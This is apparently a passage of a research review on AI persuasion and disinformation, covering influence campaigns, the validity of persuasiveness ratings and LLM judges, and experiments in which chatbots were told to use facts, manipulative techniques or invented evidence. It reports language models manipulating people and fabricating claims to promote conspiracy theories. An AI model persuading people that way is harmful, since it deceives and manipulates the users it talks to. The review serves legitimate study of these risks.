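DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Analysing published texts would not reveal some uses of AI. For example, DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used the model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

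The main reason for scepticism about real-world effects is the difficulty of getting people's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots change opinions in experiments, but argues that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them once they do. He cites estimates that political campaigns spend $48 to $75 to persuade one voter with a language model, and about $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating text is very cheap, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on reaching people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that success in experiments carries over to the real world, but warns that current persuasive ability is hard to measure.

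#### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of effective AI persuasion in politics or on social media. Much of his case comes from the US midterm elections in November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Republicans then lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

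This comparison is weak evidence about persuasion. Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The polls would also already reflect anyone who had changed their mind earlier in the campaign, so the comparison mainly tests for a late shift. An AI-generated advertisement may also use AI only for its pictures, and such an advertisement is little evidence of whether a model can write a persuasive text.

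Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that texted voters are more relevant. In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even a very persuasive chatbot could not have changed many votes this way, which supports Simon's argument about attention.

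#### Foreign campaigns

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. But newer evidence was available when he wrote. In October 2026, OpenAI rated an Iranian and a Russian campaign at 4 and 5, its first high-impact ratings, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

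The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to revise English-language articles and placed almost 100 of them in online publications under the names of seven invented authors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how a small Florida newspaper published one of these authors. The operation therefore reached established outlets, unlike most earlier operations. The scale measures a campaign's spread and impact but does not test readers' beliefs, so it is unknown whether any readers changed their minds.

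The best measurements of a deployed campaign concern attention rather than belief. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) followed 11 false Storm-1516 stories from July 2023 to December 2024, each about a luxury purchase by Ukraine's president or his wife. The stories contained words, such as "Bugatti", that people had hardly ever used in posts about the couple, so the researchers could track each story by counting posts on X that mentioned both the couple and those words.

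| Measure | Four weeks before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the couple that contain a story's keywords | under 0.1% | 7.6% | about 1% |
| Posts about the couple that allege corruption | 10.2% | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| Google searches for the couple that include the keywords | 0.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

The keyword count includes posts that mocked or debunked a story. The count of corruption allegations excludes fact-checks and is based on 40,000 posts labelled by GPT-4o mini. The model found only 58% of the posts that human coders identified as alleging corruption. If it missed the same share every week, the real rise was closer to 12 percentage points than to the measured 7. If it recognised the new stories better than other allegations, the real rise was smaller than 12 points.

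Each burst of attention was short. Over the study's 78 weeks, the 11 weeks with an extra 6.8 points raise the average by about one point, or a tenth of the usual level. But the 11 stories were only 17% of the campaign's known output in that period, so the total effect on discussion may have been much larger.

Warren and colleagues argue that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs. If a false story dominates discussion, politicians may think that their supporters believe it. In an interview with Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press, published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill describes changing the conversation as the campaign's main aim. A member of Congress linked to one of the campaign's stories, about yachts, while arguing against aid to Ukraine, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is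 flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance has also repeated a story from the campaign. Warren and colleagues did not test whether the stories changed any politician's position.

Earlier studies found that Russian troll accounts on Twitter had no effect on attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues point out that these studies compared people who saw the original posts with people who did not, so they would miss any effect on people who heard a story second-hand. This objection is reasonable and leaves open the possibility that such campaigns change minds, but it is not evidence that they do.

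The results also fit the sceptics' argument about attention better than they might seem to. Storm-1516 relied mainly on paid influencers to spread its stories, according to the French government agency Viginum. A language model cannot provide that audience by writing a better text. The researchers observed only the versions that the campaign released, so their data can't show whether different wording or closer tailoring would have made the stories spread further.

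## Ratings of persuasiveness by people, models and text scores

Published propaganda seldom comes with evidence of its effect on readers, and experiments that measure attitude change are expensive. If a personalised false story moved beliefs a tenth of a standard deviation further than the generic version, an experiment would need about 1,570 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More than 3,000 people would therefore have to read a false story.

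Researchers therefore often use cheaper substitutes. They ask readers how persuasive a text is, ask people or language models which of two texts is more persuasive, or compute a score from the wording, which requires no readers. If people prefer one version 60% of the time, about 200 judgements are enough to detect the preference.

### Readers' ratings

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people in the UK real political advertisements from Facebook. Some matched the reader's openness to experience, a personality trait. In three studies of 432 to 669 people, participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, and a warning about microtargeting made no meaningful difference. The rating scale included statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", which a reader who already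 supports the cause can agree with without changing any opinion.

The usual evidence for such ratings is a correlation among readers. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) pooled 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and measures of its actual effect. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, objects that this correlation compares people, whereas choosing between two texts requires a comparison of texts. The two comparisons can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with four readers per version:

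| Version | Ratings | Average | Change in belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| Personalised | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |

Across all eight readers, the correlation between rating and change is 0.67, but the personalised version has a higher average rating and a smaller average effect than the generic one.

Readers' ratings of a message can correlate with their later behaviour even when the message has no effect. For example, smokers who already plan to quit will probably rate an anti-smoking advertisement highly and then quit anyway.

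O'Keefe found that ratings of persuasiveness were poor predictors of which messages were more effective. In 151 pairs, the higher-rated message was more effective 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks by rating and by effectiveness was about zero. Errors in measuring the effects explain part of this. If the true difference between two messages is as large as its standard error, the better message comes out ahead in only 84% of experiments. Even perfect raters would then appear to be right only 84% of the time, though that is still far above 58%.

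Other researchers defend ratings. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys about fear appeals and found that the results fitted better with ratings leading to persuasion than with the reverse, though this analysis again relies on differences between people. Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues, in *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. Carrella and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that ratings predict later effects. However, distinguishing an anti-vaping advertisement from a control video is much easier than ranking two versions of the same story.

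Some self-reports are more reliable than ratings of persuasiveness. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another review by O'Keefe, covering 317 studies that each compared two messages. Readers' attitudes favoured the same message as their behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons, and their stated intentions did so in 102 of 109. It therefore seems safer to ask readers what they now believe or intend than what they think of the message.

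In the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, the chatbot that adapted to the participant received higher ratings, and opinions also moved towards its side more often (in 25 of 47 conversations, compared with 12 of 46 for the version that did not adapt). Only the ratings dropped clearly after the disclosure. But the experiment compared just two versions of a chatbot, so it can't show how often the higher-rated text is also the more persuasive one.

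### Choosing between two texts

Many people find it easier to compare two texts than to name the techniques in one. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) used such comparisons to build the Persuasive-Pairs dataset in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They took short English texts from news, clickbait, debates and charity appeals, and had GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral rewrite each one to sound more or less persuasive. For each of the 2,697 pairs, three people with humanities degrees had to choose the text with more persuasive language, with no option for a tie, and rate the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

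The researchers gave each choice 1, 2 or 3 points, for marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive, made the points positive for one text and negative for the other, and averaged the three people's points. Suppose positive points favour the original. If one person finds the rewrite heavily more persuasive, another finds it moderately more persuasive, and the third finds the original marginally more persuasive, the score is (−3 − 2 + 1) ÷ 3, or −1.33. A score near zero may mean that people see little difference, as with points of 1, 1 and −1, or that they disagree sharply, as with 3, −3 and 1. Both sets average 0.33.

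Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, far above the 0.12 that Sahitaj and colleagues found when people chose the main technique in a tweet. The task was easier partly because the models generated texts that were meant to differ. The researchers also had 15.9% of the annotations redone because they failed quality checks, including one for a minimum level of agreement.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the scores. On pairs it had not been trained on, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.85, compared with 0.39 for a ranking based only on the difference in length. They could then use the model to score new texts without annotators. For example, Llama 3's paraphrases scored higher when its prompt described it as a tabloid journalist rather than a science journalist.

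These scores measure style. Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as writing that aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds, so a calm personalised text could score lower than a forceful generic one and still persuade more readers.

Researchers with more than two texts can combine the choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

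A personalised text that wins 60% of its comparisons with a generic text has 1.5 times the generic text's strength. Strength reflects how consistently judges prefer a text, not how much better they think it is, so a text with a tiny advantage wins every time if every judge notices it.

People often disagree about which argument is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people chose the same argument only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A language model matched the majority choice 72% of the time. A majority vote evens out individual tastes, which makes it easier to match than one other reader's choice, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person.

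### Language models as raters

A language model can rate a false story without exposing anyone to it, but its ratings may be only weakly related to people's reactions. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta from the original poster and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately and predicted whether it would change the poster's view.

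Cohen's kappa between the predictions and the real outcomes ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so these values correspond to accuracies of 54% and 59%. Some apparent errors may come from the labels, since a poster can change their mind later in the discussion. Human onlookers might not do much better.

The wording of the task affected the predictions more than the choice of model did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted that about 80% of the replies would succeed when it played the poster, but about 20% when it acted as an observer. The percentage of texts that a model rates as persuasive therefore means little unless the wording of the task is also reported.

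Some of the models' errors could distort a comparison of personalised and generic texts. Words such as "we" and "our" had no clear relationship with success among real posters, but the odds that a model would predict success fell by about 10% with each standard deviation increase in their use. Personalised texts in AI-TRAITS used more of these words, so an LLM judge might underrate those texts.

The models also seemed to underestimate how well emotional appeals work. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded with 42% of posters, while the models predicted 24% on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Using several models as judges would not remove such errors, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

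*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more favourable result from the same forum, where an LLM judge's scores separated successful arguments from unsuccessful ones well. But this judge scored whole dialogues, which may have included the users' reactions. The researchers could not test the same score on counselling data because the data lacked the patients' reactions, which suggests that the judge had access to users' reactions in the debates. If so, it could recognise when users said they had changed their minds, which is much easier than predicting this from the argument.

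Models used as judges may also underrate false stories because they disagree with the claims. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, used 27,756 arguments to show that models rate claims they agree with as more persuasive, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A bare assertion that a model had learned to believe could score 6 or 7 out of 7, higher than a well-written argument for the other side. This penalty may cancel out when a generic and a personalised text make the same false claim equally plainly, but if the personalised text only hints at the claim, the judge may rate it higher for that reason alone.

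A judge's scores can match human data poorly because the human data are noisy. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines a dataset in which people rated their support for a claim before and after reading an argument. Anthropic had found that models' scores did not correlate well with the changes in support. But only three people read each of the 1,313 arguments. If individual changes vary by one point around an argument's true effect, and true effects vary by 0.2 points between arguments, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only 0.33 with the three-person averages.

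### The Persuasion Index

Scores based on text features are easier to inspect than a model's verdict. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, sort 15 dimensions of persuasive writing under Aristotle's three means of persuasion:

- reason, which includes evidence, logic and answers to opponents;
- the speaker's character, which includes authority and politeness;
- emotion, which includes sentiment, urgency and propaganda.

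They also draw on theories that people sometimes weigh arguments carefully and sometimes rely on cues such as the writer's apparent expertise.

The 15 dimensions contain 55 features, which the software detects mainly with word lists and simple rules. Most features get a score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches per 100 words give a feature a score of 0.63, four give 0.86 and eight give 0.98, so repeating a device soon adds little. The score for a dimension is the average of its features' scores.

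To check the index's dimensions, the researchers showed people a high-scoring and a low-scoring text and asked which showed more of the quality being measured. People chose the high-scoring text in 86% of 289 comparisons. Texts with similar scores would be harder to tell apart. The evidence dimension counts names and numbers, as does the objectivity score for the French campaign articles, so a personalised text could score higher just by naming the reader's village.

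Gong and colleagues then fitted weights for the 55 features to four datasets and tested the predictions on texts they had held back. The table shows the share of correct predictions. The column for the most common answer, calculated from the published results, gives the share a program would get right by always choosing that answer.

| Outcome to predict | Commonest answer | Index | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
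| Which argument people find more convincing | about 50% | 78% | 86% |
| Which argument has the higher quality rating | about 50% | 59% | 65% |
| Whether a reply earned a delta | 52% | 59% | 53% |
| Whether support rose by more than one point | 67% | 53% | 33% |

Both methods were best at predicting people's opinions of arguments and worst at predicting measured attitude change. The last row uses the Anthropic data, which has few readers per argument, so noise explains part of the poor result. GPT-4o labelled nearly every argument in that data as persuasive.

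The weights also varied by topic. Talking about consequences counted in an argument's favour in a debate about fatherless families (0.75) and against it in a debate about who founded Singapore (−0.60). An index that uses the same weights for every topic, such as the Persuasion Bias Index in the climate audit, is therefore unlikely to measure persuasiveness equally well across topics.

An older index gave better results for advertising. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, a score for how closely an advertisement followed persuasion principles identified the more effective advertisement in 75% of pairs, compared with 59% for consumer tests and 55% for expert judgement. However, effectiveness was measured by whether people remembered the advertisement the next day.

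### Stories that go with success

In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) studied whether storytelling is linked to success on r/ChangeMyView. Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments for stories, and smaller groups rated features such as suspense, curiosity and surprise. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to 963,253 comments.

A comment one standard deviation higher on storytelling had 1.57 times the odds of earning a delta. Only about 1% of comments earn one, so the chance rises from roughly 1.1% to 1.8%. The analysis accounted for comment length and for differences between commenters and between original posters. Of the separate features, curiosity, which leaves readers wanting to know more about past events, was most strongly linked to earning a delta (an odds ratio of 1.82).

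These correlations do not show that stories changed anyone's mind. People with first-hand experience of a subject are more likely to tell a story about it, and they may also know more. Suppose commenters with such experience write 10,000 comments, half of them with a story, and 3% earn deltas in both halves. Commenters without it write another 10,000, of which 10% contain a story, and 1% earn deltas with or without one. Then 160 of the 6,000 comments with stories earn deltas, compared with 240 of the 14,000 without. The odds ratio is 1.57, even though telling a story made no difference in either group.

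Accounting for who wrote a comment would not fully solve this, because the same person may have experience with one subject but not another. The researchers would have to add or remove the story at random and keep the rest of the argument the same.

A researcher could also draw opposite advice from the same comments, depending on how a feature is entered in the analysis. When Nabhani and colleagues measured the strength of surprise on a scale, more surprise was associated with lower odds of success (0.89), but when they recorded only whether surprise was present, it was associated with higher odds (1.51).

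### When ratings can be trusted

Ratings are the right way to measure how a text comes across. Before an experiment on fear, for example, researchers can ask a few dozen people whether the version meant to be frightening is more frightening. Researchers can also use ratings to choose a few drafts from a large set for an experiment, so that fewer people read falsehoods. They should still include some drafts with low ratings, to check whether the most effective text is among them.

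Researchers need more evidence before they can use higher ratings to claim that personalised texts change more minds. They would have to collect ratings and measure attitude change for many pairs of personalised and generic texts, with readers assigned at random, and count how often the higher-rated version also changes attitudes more. If it did so in 70% of 50 pairs, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The texts, languages and audiences should resemble those in the later study that will use the ratings. Researchers would need to test an LLM judge separately, with the prompt and role they plan to use.

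Such a test could cost more than the ratings save, because each pair needs enough readers for its effect to be measurable. It would make sense mainly if many later studies could reuse the results. Using harmless invented claims, such as the one about wind chimes, would reduce the risk to participants, but ratings that predict belief in such claims may not predict belief in claims about vaccines.

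## Experiments that vary the technique

Researchers can test whether a technique changes what readers believe by randomly choosing who reads a version of the text that uses it. A recent experiment tested techniques from the lists that classifiers use in this way. In several larger experiments, researchers instead told a chatbot how to argue, for example by using facts, stories or manipulation.

### Seven techniques in short climate statements

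*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) tested seven techniques on 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. The researchers chose techniques that a classifier had detected in news about climate change, then wrote the test statements themselves. Each participant read four true statements and four false ones. Three of the eight were neutral, and each of the other five used a different technique. Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement's main claim on a six-point scale.

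On average, adding a technique lowered agreement by 0.10 points, a very small effect (d = −0.06). Agreement fell by 0.15 points for true claims and by 0.04 for false ones, though the drop for false claims may be due to chance. For comparison, participants agreed with true claims 1.19 points more than with false ones.

These averages hide large differences between techniques. The table shows how much each technique changed agreement compared with a neutral statement. The figures for false claims are calculated from the published results.

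| Technique | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Black-and-white framing (false dilemma) | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Bandwagon | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Casting doubt | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Loaded language | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Name calling | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Thought-terminating cliché (conversation killer) | −0.25 | −0.19 |

Bruns and colleagues report that appeals to authority and black-and-white framing raised agreement with false claims and gave them an advantage over true ones. Name calling and thought-terminating clichés, such as "It's that simple", lowered agreement with both kinds of claim. The researchers suggest that people rely more on cues such as expertise when they are unsure about a claim, and that insults make a writer seem less reliable.

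Even the largest increase, 0.17 points, is small, equivalent to one reader in six moving up one step on the scale.

Participants also rated how convincing each statement was. Techniques lowered these ratings by 0.13 points, significantly more than they lowered agreement, so relying on these ratings would have overstated how much the techniques weakened a message.

The wording of the statements makes the results harder to interpret. Versions that used a technique averaged 65 words, compared with 42 for neutral ones, and participants found them harder to understand. Clumsier writing could explain some of the drop in agreement, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy participants found each statement to understand. The researchers did not check whether readers saw the techniques as distinct, and some of them overlap. One bandwagon version cited a majority of "people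 and scientists", which is partly an appeal to authority.

The experiment did not include appeals to fear, flag waving or appeals to values, so it reveals little about identity framing and covers only part of emotional appeal. It also used very short statements on a subject most participants already had an opinion about. An article has room to introduce an expert, quote them and return to them later, which might make an appeal to authority more effective or more obvious.

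### Telling a chatbot which strategy to use

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied broader strategies on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with chatbots. The researchers used 19 language models and 707 issues. For each conversation, they picked one of eight instructions at random:

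- provide plenty of facts and evidence;
- tell stories;
- show that other people agree;
- draw out the person's views before arguing, known as deep canvassing;
- appeal to the person's own moral values, known as moral reframing;
- use devices from parliamentary debates;
- choose freely among these strategies;
- simply be as persuasive as possible.

Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Chatbots given only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points further than no persuasive conversation did. Chatbots instructed to use facts moved them 10.6 points, about 2.3 more than the basic instruction. The next-best instruction added 1.4 points to the basic one, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than it.

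The result for moral reframing is especially relevant to personalised texts, because a persona indicates which values to appeal to. However, the comparison was with a chatbot that was already trying to persuade and could use moral arguments whenever they seemed useful, so the result does not show that such appeals never work.

#### Facts, length and accuracy

The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more attitude change, about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but it was very uncertain because there were only eight instructions (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Across all models, training methods and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion.

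The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. A model that follows an instruction to use facts may also write more, tell fewer stories and sound more like an expert. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction worked, but not that each extra claim added 0.3 points.

Instructions about emotion have similar side effects. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), researchers had models add imagery, storytelling, loaded words or vivid language to short arguments. The models also lengthened the arguments by 12 to 17 tokens on average. When Llama 3.3 added vivid language, annotators rated the results as slightly less emotional than the originals, the opposite of the intended effect.

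Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The instruction to use facts made the chatbots less accurate in many cases. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with that instruction and 78% with the other instructions.

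It is less clear whether the false claims helped to persuade people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to make up information, its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary facts instruction, a difference that may be due to chance. The test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, however, a higher number of inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

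#### The effect of personalisation

The same experiments tested three methods of personalisation. The researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on personalised conversations, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. The last two methods also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of the gain from the facts instruction. None of the three methods added more than one point.

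This estimate probably understates the full effect of tailoring, because the chatbots in the comparison group could also respond to what people wrote. If someone mentioned their children, a chatbot could talk about schools without having a profile. The 0.43 points measure only the benefit of giving the chatbot extra information about the person.

### The same instruction in newer models

The advantage of the facts instruction does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people, using models released in 2025. For the second experiment, the table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people on its side, compared with a control group.

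| Model | Basic instruction | Facts instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The instruction seems to have helped Claude and Grok, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. In the first experiment it had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Averaged across models, it made no clear difference. An instruction that names a strategy is therefore a different treatment for each model, because each carries it out differently and loses something different in doing so.

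Chen and colleagues also used an LLM to rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Opinions moved 0.38 points further on a five-point scale with each extra rating point for calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition. They moved 0.33 points less with each extra point for rebutting the participant's views. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference (0.01).

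These correlations could arise partly because a reader's change of opinion affects which technique the chatbot uses. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded, and more likely to keep rebutting someone it has not. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against reading the results as causal. Texts written in advance avoid this problem, because the writer cannot react to the reader.

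### Instructions to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the number of techniques. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it to pursue that goal with manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform and false urgency. In another, the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use these techniques. A control group read one-sided information cards.

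In conversations about public policy, an LLM judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of the model's replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it. Both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

The results for other topics were mixed. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that already leaned towards its position, but not at reversing opposing ones. On health supplements, it reversed more beliefs than the other version. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they could not measure how closely the number of techniques correlated with the effect for the other topics.

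The instructions also differed in more than one respect. The researchers told the less manipulative version not to deceive people or invent information, which may have made it more credible or deprived it of useful arguments. The study could also have missed a modest difference, since each measure of belief change covered only some of the participants. Still, if the number of manipulative techniques strongly affected persuasion, a threefold difference in that number should have produced a clear gap.

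### Requiring accuracy

Those experiments mostly concerned opinions and choices rather than false stories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied claims closer to disinformation. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Automatic fact-checking classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Participants who had heard the model argue for a theory then received a correction. In the first two experiments, this brought their average belief below its starting level.

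The table shows the average change in belief in those three experiments, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-checking software rated as false when the model argued for a theory.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
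| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Requiring the model to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and did little to weaken its arguments against them. About two-fifths of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In the rest, the accurate version had 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points.

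A model can raise belief in a false theory while making mostly true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues attribute this to how the model selected and presented true facts. Counting techniques or checking claims one by one can miss this.

The accuracy requirement was in a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the accurate version. They were also about 11 years younger on average than participants in the other two experiments. But the arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, which suggests that this group was not simply harder to persuade.

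A fourth experiment used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its supporting claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, and 89% of its claims were false. This comparison provides no evidence that making more false claims increases belief, though the models also differed in many other ways.

Belief in the theory also rose more clearly than willingness to spread it. The share of people who said they would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after they talked to Claude, but this increase may be due to chance.

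### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has since compared newer models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations in which 6,923 people took part. Most of the conversations were about UK policies, and the AI persuaders were instructed to use information. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved agreement on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The two figures for AI are calculated from the published differences.

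| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The elite debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as high as the AI average.

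The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

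As in the 2025 experiments, the researchers did not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limit also made the AI slower, briefer and seem more human, and participants felt less understood. Extra claims might persuade by adding evidence, by making it more likely that one of them suits the reader, or by making the case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

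The analysis of wording gives little support to the idea that forceful language explains the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so counting them would have ranked it below the people it outperformed. It also used fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce its advantage. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

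Most of the attitude change faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### From conversations to articles

Results from conversations may not carry over to a false news article. A chatbot can find out why someone doubts a claim and answer that doubt, while an article can only address doubts its writer anticipated. Some strategies, such as deep canvassing, require a reply from the reader. A conversation with 37 claims contains far more material than a typical social media post.

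In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The messages still moved people's opinions by about 7 points, calculated from these differences. But the researchers did not publish a comparison of the eight strategies in such messages. Adding facts might help less in an article than in a conversation, because a reader can stop after the first paragraph.

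### Effects that cancel out

A technique can have no average effect and still change many minds. Suppose an appeal to "our grandparents' ways" raises belief in the wind chime story by 6 points among traditional gardeners in Eastmere and lowers it by 6 points among the other gardeners there. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, but a campaign that sent the appeal only to traditional gardeners would still raise belief among them by 6 points.

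Testing whether a technique affects some groups more than others takes very large samples. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Researchers also have to choose the groups in advance, or they risk finding differences that are due to chance.

Bruns and colleagues report that techniques had more influence on people with strong beliefs about climate change, whether for or against. However, they measured influence as the absolute difference between a person's average agreement with technique statements and with neutral ones. Each person saw three neutral statements, so the numbers of true and false ones could not be equal. If two were true and one false, a person who gave every true claim a 6 and every false one a 1 would average 4.3 on them. The same person would average 3.0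 on the five technique statements, of which two were true and three false. The difference would be 1.3 points even if the techniques had no effect. For a person with weaker beliefs who answered 4 and 3 instead, it would be less than 0.3. The design could therefore explain part of the reported pattern.

Costello and colleagues looked for differences between people across all four of their experiments. The estimated gap in final belief between hearing the case for a conspiracy theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable. People who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to move. Age and political identification, which personas typically include, showed no reliable relationship with how easily people were moved. They might still affect which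 technique works best on someone, but the researchers did not test this.

### What a higher technique count implies

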